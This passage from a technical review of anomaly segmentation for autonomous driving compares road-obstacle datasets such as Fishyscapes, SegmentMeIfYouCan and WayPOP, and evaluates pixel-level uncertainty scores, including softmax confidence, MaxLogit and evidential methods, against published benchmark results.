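Chan and colleagues consider the surroundings in Lost and Found close to those in Cityscapes, while Blum and colleagues call the street scenery very different, with small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks. Both descriptions are fair, because the type of street differs but the camera setup, country and clear weather are much the same. These similarities probably matter more to a network that reacts to texture. Softmax confidence, for example, reached an AP of 30.1 on the cleaned Lost and Found test set but only 15.7 on RoadObstacle21.

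### Video and panoramic datasets

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduces datasets that follow obstacles over many frames, as a car's camera does. Unlike single images, they can show how early a detector finds an obstacle and whether it later loses track of it.

The Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) dataset consists of 20 real videos in which a car approaches one or two objects on the road from 20 metres away. The 13 types of object include bags, umbrellas, toys and scooters, all outside the Cityscapes classes. Annotators labelled every eighth frame, 1,129 in total, and recorded the distance to each object. As in RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is void. Its simulated companion dataset, CARLA-WildLife, has 26 sequences and 18 types of object.

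The objects in SOS do not move. Maag and colleagues recorded moving objects, mostly dogs, balls, skateboards and bags, in the 44 videos of the Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS). They released WOS without labels, so it could not be used to score methods at first, but labels have since been added. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) used 938 labelled frames from it.

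Both datasets follow an object through a single camera. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to five synchronised cameras around a car, where an object can leave one view and reappear in another. A method must outline each unknown object and give it the same identity in every frame and camera, while also segmenting the known classes.

WayPOP starts from 20 real driving sequences published by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. The team inserted about 670 different 3D models from Objaverse, an online collection, in several steps:

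1. Software and people removed models that resembled a known class, had defects or would look implausible in a street.
2. LiDAR measurements of the scene showed where there was flat, visible ground, and the software chose positions on roads, pavements and other surfaces.
3. Each object received a fixed position in three dimensions, so its place in every image followed from the recorded movement of the car.
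4. A renderer lit the object according to the position of the sun and the weather, and the software then adjusted its colours to match the photograph.
5. Depth measurements determined which parts of the object a passing car or a post should hide, and people corrected mistakes.

WayPOP has 21,300 images with 53,452 outlines of unknown objects, or about 2.5 per image. The images come from the same 20 sequences, which the team divided into 40 clips and rendered twice with different objects, so the dataset has many more kinds of object than kinds of street. None of the inserted objects move, and some hidden edges and lighting are imperfect. The software also placed smaller objects near the car and larger ones farther away, which keeps them visible but excludes many small, distant obstacles.

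WayPOP tests tracking as well as anomaly segmentation, so a low score may not reflect a failure to detect unknown objects. When Mohan and colleagues gave a tracker the correct outlines, it still scored only 61.6 out of 100 for keeping the identities of unknown objects consistent.

### The datasets side by side

The table covers the test images. "Share of image" is the percentage of all pixels that are anomalous, and "share of scored pixels" is the same percentage with void pixels excluded. Dashes mark missing figures. The pixel shares for Fishyscapes Lost and Found are from its public validation images, and those for Fishyscapes Web are for the March 2019 version.

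| Dataset | Origin of the unknown objects | Images | Kinds of object | Share of image | Share of scored pixels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Placed on real roads | 1,203 | 35 | 0.12% | 0.8% | Public |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted from Pascal VOC | 1,000 | 12 | About 2% | 2.4% | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Web | Pasted from web pictures | – | Changes with each version | – | 2.7% | Hidden |
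| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Placed on real roads | 275 | 7 | 0.23% | 0.3% | Hidden |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 1,500 | 250 models | – | – | Public |
| BDD-Anomaly | Classes withheld from training | 810 | 3 | 0.83% | 1.0% | Public |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | 26 | 13.83% | 14.4% | Hidden |
| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on real roads | 327 | 31 | 0.12% | 0.3% | Hidden |
| SOS | Placed on real roads | 1,129 | 13 | – | – | Public |
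| WOS | Moving objects in real videos | 938 | – | – | – | Added after release |
| WayPOP | 3D models rendered into real video | 19,665 | About 670 models | – | – | Access by registration |

Random guessing earns an AP about equal to the share of scored pixels that are labeled as anomalies or obstacles. An AP of 20% is therefore little better than chance on RoadAnomaly21, but more than 60 times better than chance on RoadObstacle21, so a method's AP on the two tracks is weak evidence of which track is harder for it.

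What counts as unknown also differs between datasets. A motorcycle is a known class in the Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets but an anomaly in StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. In WayPOP, the known classes are 22 of Waymo's 28. The list leaves out categories such as *bird* and *ground animal*, presumably because the inserted models include animals. When a network trained for one dataset is tested on another, some of its known classes can become anomalies, or the reverse.

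### Pasted, simulated or real?

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards partly because they distrusted pasted objects, which may have sharp edges, stand at an odd angle or be lit from the wrong side. They illustrated the lighting mismatch by drawing the estimated direction of the light on a Fishyscapes image. Software for exposing manipulated photographs can find such inconsistencies, so an anomaly detector could also score well by finding signs of editing. That would not help it detect real objects on a road.

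To counter this, Blum and colleagues soften the outline of each web object in Fishyscapes, match its brightness and colours to the scene, and add noise. From June 2019 they also added blur to imitate movement and glow to imitate overexposure. These steps hide the edges fairly well, but an object can still be lit from the wrong side. Adjusting its brightness does not change that, and the team left out corrections to shadows and lighting that require a 3D model of the object.

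The hidden test images in Fishyscapes Static stop teams from training on the exact objects in the test. Teams can still train a network to recognise pasted objects in general, because anyone can paste Pascal VOC objects into Cityscapes images. Many methods that use outlier exposure paste objects from the COCO dataset into their training images in much the same way. If a network learns to recognise the pasting, its score on Fishyscapes Static will rise.

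Blum and colleagues included the Lost and Found images largely to catch methods that detect the editing instead of the unknown object. A method that does well on Static but poorly on real photographs may be doing this, but the real objects are also much smaller and lie in other kinds of street, which could also explain the gap. Bogdoll and colleagues mention a more direct check in Fishyscapes, which is to paste in objects from known classes. If a detector flags a pasted car as readily as a pasted cow, it is reacting to the pasting. This check changes only the class of the object, so it gives much clearer evidence than comparing two datasets.

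Simulation removes the seams because the software renders the object and the street together, with the same light. Chan and colleagues still reject it, along with pasting, as unrealistic and unrepresentative of what happens on real roads. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the objects in StreetHazards may have the wrong size or stand where they would never occur. Maag and colleagues add that most of them are in the background or off the road, where they pose no danger. Because a network trained and tested in CARLA gets the same kind of image both times, StreetHazards can show whether one score separates unfamiliar objects better than another, but not how often either would fail on a real street.

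BDD-Anomaly was meant to supply the missing realism, but Chan and colleagues found labelling errors in it. Some ordinary objects are labelled *train* or *bicycle* and so count as anomalies, which penalises a detector that correctly treats them as ordinary. Chan and colleagues also point out that three anomaly classes are very few. Hendrycks and colleagues had defended the dataset on this point by noting that it contains many more individual objects than Lost and Found, but testing a detector on many bicycles reveals little about how it would treat a different kind of object, such as a mattress.

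Their remaining complaint is that bicycles, motorcycles and trains are not really unknown, because they appear in Cityscapes. This is true for a network trained on Cityscapes, but Hendrycks and colleagues intended the network to learn from the 6,280 BDD100K images that contain none of the three. The complaint is therefore more about how people use BDD-Anomaly than about its design.

Real objects have drawbacks too. Staging a scene takes time, and putting a sofa in front of fast traffic is unsafe. As a result, the most dangerous situations are missing from real data, as Bogdoll and colleagues note. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the streets and objects in RoadObstacle21 are strongly European. They add that their datasets are far too small to represent every type of anomaly and cannot be used to certify that a system is fit for the road.

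WayPOP, the latest attempt at a compromise, places rendered 3D objects in photographs of real streets, whereas the streets in StreetHazards are synthetic. Using 3D models allows the shading that Fishyscapes had to leave out. The images are still edited, so the known-class check would be as useful there as in Fishyscapes. RoadObstacle21 and the versions of Lost and Found remain the best evidence of how a detector would do on an actual road, although they cover a small range of places. The synthetic sets are more useful for testing whether a method works on many kinds of object.

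### Which leaderboards still take entries

SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes both keep their test labels private. Chan and colleagues publish the SegmentMeIfYouCan test images and score the predictions that teams send in, so a team can look at the images and adjust its method by eye. In the benchmark's RoadAnomaly21 dataset, 32 of the 100 images come from a smaller dataset that was already public in 2019. Fishyscapes is stricter because it runs the submitted program itself, which takes more work for everyone involved.

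SegmentMeIfYouCan still appears to be active. In 2026, Varghese and colleagues reported scores for a new method on both of its tracks, which they could hardly have obtained without the hidden labels. It is less clear whether Fishyscapes still accepts programs or renews its Web images. CAOS had no public leaderboard when Chan and colleagues reviewed it in 2021. Researchers can calculate their own scores on CAOS, Lost and Found and SOS from the public labels, so readers have to trust that they did not tune their methods on the test images.

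## Do anomaly scores designed for whole images work on pixels?

A segmentation network produces a set of logits for every pixel, so researchers can apply most scores built for image classifiers to each pixel. The earliest pixel-level detectors worked this way, and most did much worse than their image-level counterparts.

### Scores from a single prediction

Softmax confidence needs the least adaptation and uses only the highest class probability at each pixel. Softmax entropy uses all of them. If $p_z^c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ at pixel $z$, the entropy is

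$$H(p_z)=-\sum_c p_z^c\log p_z^c.$$

Softmax confidence and entropy can rank pixels differently. Suppose one pixel lies between road and pavement and gets 50% for each, while another gets 50% for road and the rest spread evenly over the other 18 classes. Both pixels have the same softmax confidence, but the first has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 2.14, so entropy ranks the second as more anomalous.

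ODIN, an extension of softmax confidence, divides the logits by a constant $t$, called the temperature, before the softmax. It also changes each colour value in the image $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the highest probability:

$$\tilde{x}_z=x_z+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_z}\log\max_c\sigma_c\big(f_z(x)/t\big)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax and $f_z$ the logits at the pixel. The score is then one minus the softmax confidence on the altered image. ODIN relies on familiar content gaining more confidence from the change than unfamiliar content does. Computing the change takes a backward pass through the whole network, and Blum and colleagues ran out of graphics memory when they tried it on a large segmentation network. The temperature alone helped little, so they left ODIN out of Fishyscapes.

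### Scores from repeated predictions

Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards and runs the same image through the network $M$ times to get $M$ slightly different predictions. An ensemble gets its $M$ predictions from separate networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random initial weights.

A common score for both is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

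$$I_z=H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_z^{(m)}\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\left(p_z^{(m)}\right).$$

If one run gives 100% for road and another gives 100% for car, the mutual information is 0.69. If both runs give 50% for each, it is zero, because the two predictions are the same, even though each is ambiguous. Shoeb and colleagues use this difference to explain why entropy alone is a poor sign of an unknown object. Entropy combines epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the image. Mutual information estimates only the epistemic part, but it is also zero when every run labels a crate *road* with full confidence.

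### Scores from internal features

Before computing logits, a network converts each small area of the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing that area. Feature-based scores measure how unusual this vector is compared with those from the training images.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the vectors of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. For a feature vector $h_z$, it takes the distance to the closest class:

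$$s_z=\min_c\,(h_z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h_z-\mu_c).$$

A deviation counts for more in a direction where the class varies little.

Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They store vectors from the training images and measure the distance from a new vector to the nearest stored ones. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) keeps 100,000 vectors and uses the average distance to the nearest three.

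Blum and colleagues wanted to avoid storing and searching so many vectors, so they trained a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network $g$ that maps each feature vector $h$ to a vector $\eta=g(h)$ of the same length, in such a way that the mapped training vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the original vector is then

$$\log p(h)=\log p(\eta)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|,$$

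where the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $h$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(h)$, which papers call the embedding density score. Feature maps are usually coarser than the image, so the detector has to enlarge the resulting score map.

### The first Fishyscapes results

Blum and colleagues published the first broad comparison of these scores in 2019. The table gives AP in percent.

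| Score | Lost and Found (real objects) | Static (pasted) | Web, March 2019 (pasted) | Web, June 2019 (pasted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 15.4 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.8 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.5 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Normalizing flow, one layer | 3.0 | 40.9 | 61.2 | 30.4 |
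| Normalizing flows, several layers | 4.3 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 |

Softmax confidence was about six times better than chance on the real objects, but far too weak to use. The best density variant used a separate flow for each of several layers and took the lowest of their scores, so a pixel scored high only if it looked unusual at every layer. It reached 62.1 on the pasted objects in Static but only 4.3 on real ones.

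The real objects are smaller, which explains part of that gap. The two Web versions are a better comparison, because both contain pasted objects and their chance levels are almost the same. Between March and June, the team improved the processing that blends the objects into the street. The AP of the best density variant fell from 78.9 to 41.9, while the AP of softmax confidence, entropy and dropout did not fall. The June objects were therefore probably no harder in general, and the density score had probably been responding partly to how the March objects were pasted in.

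Dropout did better than the density scores on real objects, but adding dropout layers and retraining made the network less accurate at segmenting the known classes of Cityscapes. Its mean IoU over those classes (mIoU), the standard measure of segmentation accuracy, fell from 80.3% to 73.8%.

### Do the best image scores stay the best?

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) tested whether image-level anomaly scores work on pixels, using seven scores and two networks trained on Cityscapes. One test used SUN, a varied set of indoor and outdoor photographs. Another used Indian street scenes, with cars as the normal class and auto-rickshaws as the unknown one.

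In the original image-level papers, the anomaly scores reached about 0.95 or more on the usual measures. All of them did much worse on pixels, and their ranking changed. The ranking also depended on the network. Mutual information was among the worst scores with PSPNet, but with DeepLabv3+ it was the best on most measures for the Indian scenes. ODIN did well throughout, but choosing its temperature using examples of anomalies gave it an advantage.

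Chan and colleagues' 2021 results on SegmentMeIfYouCan show the same instability on real road images. The table adds entropy figures from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026). AP and FPR95 are percentages, and the Lost and Found column uses the cleaned test set.

| Score | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Lost and Found AP |
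|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 30.0 | 73.0 | 28.4 | 26.7 | 47.1 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 55.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 |
| Normalizing flow | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 61.7 |

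Random guessing would give an AP of about 14.4 on RoadAnomaly21, so the ensemble barely beat it. The flow had the highest AP in the table on RoadAnomaly21 and Lost and Found, but the lowest on RoadObstacle21. For comparison, a network trained on outliers reached an AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1 on RoadObstacle21.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the score. Chan and colleagues ran softmax confidence, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on a network with an mIoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images, but ran dropout and the flow on an older network with 80.3%. Some of dropout's disadvantage may come from the weaker network.

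### Uncertain borders and confident mistakes

Borders between known classes cause a problem for pixel-level scoring that whole-image scoring doesn't have. Where road meets pavement, a segmentation network often gives a mixed prediction, which raises many anomaly scores. Angus and colleagues saw bright outlines around known classes in all their example anomaly maps. They also tested a network with an extra output trained to predict the network's errors. This method beats softmax confidence on whole images, but with PSPNet it did worse on pixels, apparently because it had mostly learned to mark borders, where segmentation errors are common.

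However, filtering out the outlines improved the team's results by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so borders were not the main problem in their tests. The filter might matter more on a real road, where a small obstacle can have fewer pixels than the outlines of the known objects around it. In the SUN test, about a quarter of the pixels were anomalous. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026), which takes its confidence from a large pretrained segmentation model, still reports false alarms at borders, as well as on textured road.

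Overconfidence causes the opposite error, in which the network labels an unknown object as something familiar with high confidence. Both of Angus and colleagues' networks classified an auto-rickshaw as a car, with entropy similar to that of the real cars nearby. A flooded road also received the label *road* and a low anomaly score.

Averaging several predictions cannot fix this if they all make the same mistake, which may partly explain the ensemble's poor results. Its FPR95 of 77.2% on RoadObstacle21 means that about 5% of the obstacle pixels scored lower than 77% of the road pixels, as they would if all the networks agreed on the wrong label. Longer training can also make anomaly detection worse. Galesso and colleagues observed that it tends to peak before the segmentation training has fully converged, then declines as the network becomes overconfident.

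### New road surfaces

Density scores do not depend on the network being unsure of its label, but they respond to anything that looks unlike the training images, including gravel or wet brick. Chan and colleagues say this caused the poor results on RoadObstacle21, which has many road surfaces that Cityscapes lacks.

The flow's AP was 61.7 on Lost and Found, where the roads resemble those in Cityscapes, and 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. At the most lenient overlap threshold, it found 243 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, compared with 133 for softmax confidence. But it also produced 10,972 false components on the road, or about 34 per image, while softmax confidence produced 1,494. These counts exclude predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels, which the benchmark removes.

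The AP of Mahalanobis distance also fell between the two datasets, from 55.0 to 20.9, but stayed above that of softmax confidence on both. This may be because it uses features from just before the final layer, which may depend less on texture than those the flow used, but the different networks could also explain it.

### The cost of repeated passes

A car needs a new score map several times a second. On the graphics card that Chan and colleagues used, softmax confidence took 1.17 seconds per image, the flow 10.66, ODIN 16.74, Monte Carlo dropout 19.68 and Mahalanobis distance 63.60. These times include segmentation and come from networks of different sizes.

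Newer hardware and software have made these methods faster, but dropout still takes several times as long as a single pass. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports 59 milliseconds for a normal prediction on Cityscapes and 656 for dropout. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.8 metres during the first and 9 metres during the second. Memory limits also led Angus and colleagues to leave out an ensemble method and kept them from running Mahalanobis distance on the larger of their two networks. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes repeated passes and multiple models as still too demanding for small on-board computers.

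### Uncertainty methods since 2021

Scores designed for whole images now rank near the bottom. Among the 25 obstacle-track entries that Shoeb and colleagues list by AP, softmax confidence is 21st, Monte Carlo dropout 23rd, the ensemble 24th and the normalizing flow last. The highest-ranked uncertainty method, maximised entropy, is 12th, but it trains on outliers. A newer score called PGN, which measures how strongly a pixel's loss would change the network's weights, has an AP of 69.3 on Lost and Found but only 16.5 on RoadObstacle21, barely better than softmax confidence.

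Better features have helped some of the old scores. Galesso and colleagues applied the same nearest-neighbour method to several networks and tested it on RoadAnomaly, the smaller predecessor of RoadAnomaly21. Its AP was 27.8 with ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 79.5 with ViT-S, a transformer. Both networks were trained on ordinary photographs and Cityscapes, without any anomalies. The poor results of nearest neighbours in 2019 were therefore at least partly due to the features. Shoeb and colleagues tested softmax entropy on a network built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. Its AP on RoadObstacle21 was 42.7, compared with 28.4 in the table above, but on Lost and Found it was lower, at 36.9 compared with 47.1. MaxLogit, which skips the softmax, did much better on that dataset with the same network.

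Evidential deep learning tries to measure a lack of knowledge in a single pass. Instead of applying a softmax, the network converts its logits into non-negative amounts of evidence $e_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. These define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_c=e_c+1,\qquad S=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c,\qquad p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{S},\qquad U=\frac{C}{S}.$$

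The anomaly score is $U$. With 19 classes and no evidence, $S$ is 19 and $U$ is 1. With 81 units of evidence for road, $S$ is 100, $U$ is 0.19 and the probability of road is 82%. If the 81 units are split equally between road and pavement, the highest probability drops to 41.5%, but $U$ stays at 0.19. In principle, this should prevent false alarms at borders, because the network has plenty of evidence there, even though it conflicts.

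Blum and colleagues had already tried a related Dirichlet method in 2019. Its AP of 34.3 on their real objects was the best of any method, but it used void pixels as outliers, lowered the mIoU from 80.3% to 70.5% and was often unstable in training.

Evidential networks usually learn by minimising a squared error, which pushes them towards full confidence in one class. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, proposed minimising the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, from the predicted classes to the correct one. If all classes are equally far apart, the loss is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class $y$. Replacing the squared error with this loss raised AP from 25.7 to 47.5 on Lost and Found and from 33.4 to 39.7 on RoadAnomaly21,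 but only from 1.6 to 4.1 on RoadObstacle21. A mixture of the two losses usually worked better than either alone.

The 2026 study extends the method to other versions of the Wasserstein loss and to SegFormer, a transformer network. Its main model, built on DeepLabv3+, has about twice the AP of softmax confidence on RoadAnomaly21 (57.9) but less than half on RoadObstacle21 (7.1). The paper's conclusion describes the gains on RoadObstacle21 as particularly clear, which contradicts its own comparison.

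SegFormer did better, with an AP of up to 64.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and 42.1 on RoadObstacle21. These are the best results from many settings on each dataset, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. SegFormer also lost less accuracy on ordinary segmentation. Its mIoU fell from 84.0% to about 80.5%, while DeepLabv3+ fell from 80.1% to an average of 56.1% with the version of the loss used in the main model. A drop as large as DeepLabv3+'s would be hard to justify in a car, which needs to recognise pedestrians far more often than unusual objects such as lost crates.

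*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines uncertainty with training on outliers. It leaves the segmentation network unchanged and uses uncertainty to account for differences between the training outliers and the unknown objects on the road.

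## Does the largest logit find unknown road objects better than softmax confidence?

Softmax confidence and entropy both discard the overall level of a pixel's logits. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score that keeps it, MaxLogit, which is the negative of the largest logit:

$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x)=-\max_k f(x)_k.$$

Any network that computes a softmax has already computed the logits, so MaxLogit needs no retraining and almost no extra time. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim the formula is mathematically new. They developed it mainly for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, where the probability for a familiar object can be spread over many similar classes. They also tested it on street scenes.

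### An example with 19 classes

Suppose a network has the 19 Cityscapes classes. A pixel at the edge of the road has logits of 10 for road and 10 for pavement, and 0 for the other 17 classes. A pixel on a lost crate has a logit of 4 for road and 0 for the other 18. Their softmax confidences are

$$\frac{e^{10}}{2e^{10}+17}\approx 0.50\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+18}\approx 0.75.$$

Softmax confidence therefore ranks the edge of the road as more anomalous than the crate. MaxLogit scores the road-edge pixel −10 and the crate pixel −4, so it correctly ranks the crate as more anomalous.

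The logarithm of the softmax confidence shows where the two scores differ:

$$\log\max_k p(y=k\mid x)=\max_k f(x)_k-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp f(x)_i.$$

The last term grows when a second class also has a high logit, so softmax confidence falls at pixels with two plausible classes. MaxLogit leaves this term out. The negative logarithm of the sum is also an anomaly score, called energy. With 19 classes, energy and MaxLogit never differ by more than log 19, or about 2.9.

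MaxLogit can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a pixel on a real pole has a logit of 3 for pole and −5 for every other class, while a pixel on an unknown object has a logit of 5 for one class and 4 for the other 18. Softmax confidence is 0.99 for the pole and 0.13 for the unknown object, so it correctly ranks the unknown object as more anomalous. MaxLogit ranks the pole as more anomalous because 3 is less than 5. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. Only experiments can show which mistake is more common.

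### The first test on street scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues compared six detectors on the two datasets of their CAOS benchmark, the simulated StreetHazards and the real-world BDD-Anomaly. Five used the segmentation network PSPNet with a ResNet-101 encoder, trained for 20 passes over the training images. The sixth used an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce street images, and scored each pixel by its reconstruction error. The "confidence branch" is an extra output trained to estimate how reliable each prediction is, and the "background" detector uses the probability of the background class as the anomaly score. All figures are percentages, averaged over images.

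| Detector | StreetHazards FPR95 | StreetHazards AP | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 33.7 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| Confidence branch | 68.4 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 3.9 |
| Background class | 69.0 | 4.5 | 40.1 | 1.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.4 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 4.3 |
| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 2.2 | 74.1 | 0.7 |
| MaxLogit | 26.5 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 5.4 |

MaxLogit scored best on every measure. The background class did poorly, even though it is supposed to hold whatever fits in no other class. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this class may not correspond to rare visual features.

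Even the best APs are very low, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to the rarity of anomalous pixels. In an average BDD-Anomaly frame, only about 5% of the pixels flagged at MaxLogit's threshold for 95% recall would be anomalous. But maximised entropy reached an AP of 85.1 on RoadObstacle21, even though obstacles fill only 0.3% of the scored pixels there. The low APs in CAOS therefore also reflect how many normal pixels the detectors confuse with anomalies.

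On BDD-Anomaly, the autoencoder's AP is 0.7%, slightly below the 0.83% expected by chance, which is the share of pixels that are anomalous. By this metric, Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong to write that all six detectors did substantially better than chance. They also did not test softmax entropy, which takes as little compute as MaxLogit and usually detects anomalies better than softmax confidence.

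### Repeating the comparison

Three later studies included entropy in the comparison. The first four rows of the table come from *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022), which reused the CAOS datasets with smaller encoders. The next three come from *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which used Fishyscapes and RoadAnomaly. The last three come from *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), which used three sets of video frames, including Lidar SOD, a dataset of small obstacles.

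| Test | AP, softmax confidence | AP, entropy | AP, MaxLogit | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards, DeepLabV3 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| StreetHazards, PSPNet | 9.7 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| BDD-Anomaly, DeepLabV3 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 22.5 | 15.6 |
| BDD-Anomaly, PSPNet | 6.8 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 6.0 | 13.9 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 38.1 |
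| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 14.2 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 28.5 |
| RoadAnomaly | 20.6 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 |
| Lost and Found | 7.3 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 56.1 | 36.1 |
| SOS | 72.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Lidar SOD | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 27.1 | 26.1 |

MaxLogit has a higher AP than softmax confidence in nine of the ten tests, and the two are practically equal on Lidar SOD. MaxLogit's advantage over entropy is smaller in most cases. On BDD-Anomaly, replacing softmax confidence with entropy gives at least 80% of the AP improvement that MaxLogit gives.

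MaxLogit improves FPR95 less reliably. It did worse than softmax confidence on StreetHazards with both networks, which contradicts the original result. Jung and colleagues also found it worse on Fishyscapes Lost and Found with a ResNet50 encoder, where FPR95 was 45.0% with softmax confidence and 49.0% with MaxLogit. AP and FPR95 can both be high if MaxLogit ranks most of the anomalous pixels better but gives a few of them very low anomaly scores.

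Galesso and colleagues reduced this problem by adding several small prediction heads to the network, each using a different amount of the surrounding scene, and averaging their logits before taking the maximum. On StreetHazards, this lowered MaxLogit's FPR95 from 23.3% to 17.6% with DeepLabV3 and from 27.7% to 20.5% with PSPNet. With DeepLabV3, the extra heads added 8 milliseconds to a 113-millisecond forward pass.

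MaxLogit's largest advantage over softmax confidence in the video study was in frame-to-frame consistency, where it scored 60.2 against 13.3 on SOS and 52.1 against 22.8 on Lost and Found (higher is better). This consistency would be useful in a car, which shouldn't brake for a patch that appears in a single frame. Component F1 also rose, from 25.9 to 31.4 on SOS and from 35.6 to 44.3 on Lost and Found. Energy did much worse than MaxLogit on both datasets, with an AP of 65.9 on SOS and 6.2 on Lost and Found, although the two formulas are similar.

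An appendix to the final 2022 text by Hendrycks and colleagues swaps two MaxLogit results that it cites from Jung and colleagues. It gives an AP of 38.1 and an FPR95 of 18.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but Jung and colleagues report an AP of 18.8 and an FPR95 of 38.1%, as in the table above.

### Does a hand-off protect the borders?

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that both scores produce false alarms along the borders between known classes, but that MaxLogit produces fewer. They suggest that a "hand-off" between classes may explain this. Where road meets pavement, softmax confidence drops because two classes compete, but the largest logit can stay the same if the pavement logit rises before the road logit falls.

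Suppose the road logit is 10 on one side of the border and the pavement logit is 10 on the other. If both are 10 at the border, the largest logit doesn't change, although the confidence falls to 0.50. But if one falls steadily from 10 to 0 while the other rises from 0 to 10, both are 5 halfway across. The MaxLogit score then rises from −10 to −5, nearly as high as the crate's −4. Upsampling can cause this crossover, because many networks compute logits on a coarser grid than the image and fill in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of neighbouring values.

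There was little evidence for the hand-off from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues compared example maps by eye, with the top 10% of scores highlighted, and reported no measurements of the logits across a border. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), co-author Steven Basart's thesis, explains the same maps differently. It proposes that logits vary over a wider range than probabilities, so borders stay sharper after interpolation, while interpolated softmax confidences blur and cause more pixels to pass as normal. The last step is puzzling, because softmax confidence would produce fewer false alarms if more pixels passed as normal.

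Later work found many border errors with MaxLogit. In Jung and colleagues' example images, both MaxLogit and softmax confidence flagged border pixels at the threshold for 95% recall. *RbA* (2022) found that in Mask2Former, a mask-based network, border pixels often get weak scores for several classes instead of a strong score for one. The largest score is then low, so MaxLogit flags the border as an unknown object. The RbA score adds the scores for all classes, so two weak scores count for more than one. This is direct evidence that Mask2Former doesn't switch cleanly from one class's high score to another's at borders, but PSPNet computes its logits differently and may behave differently.

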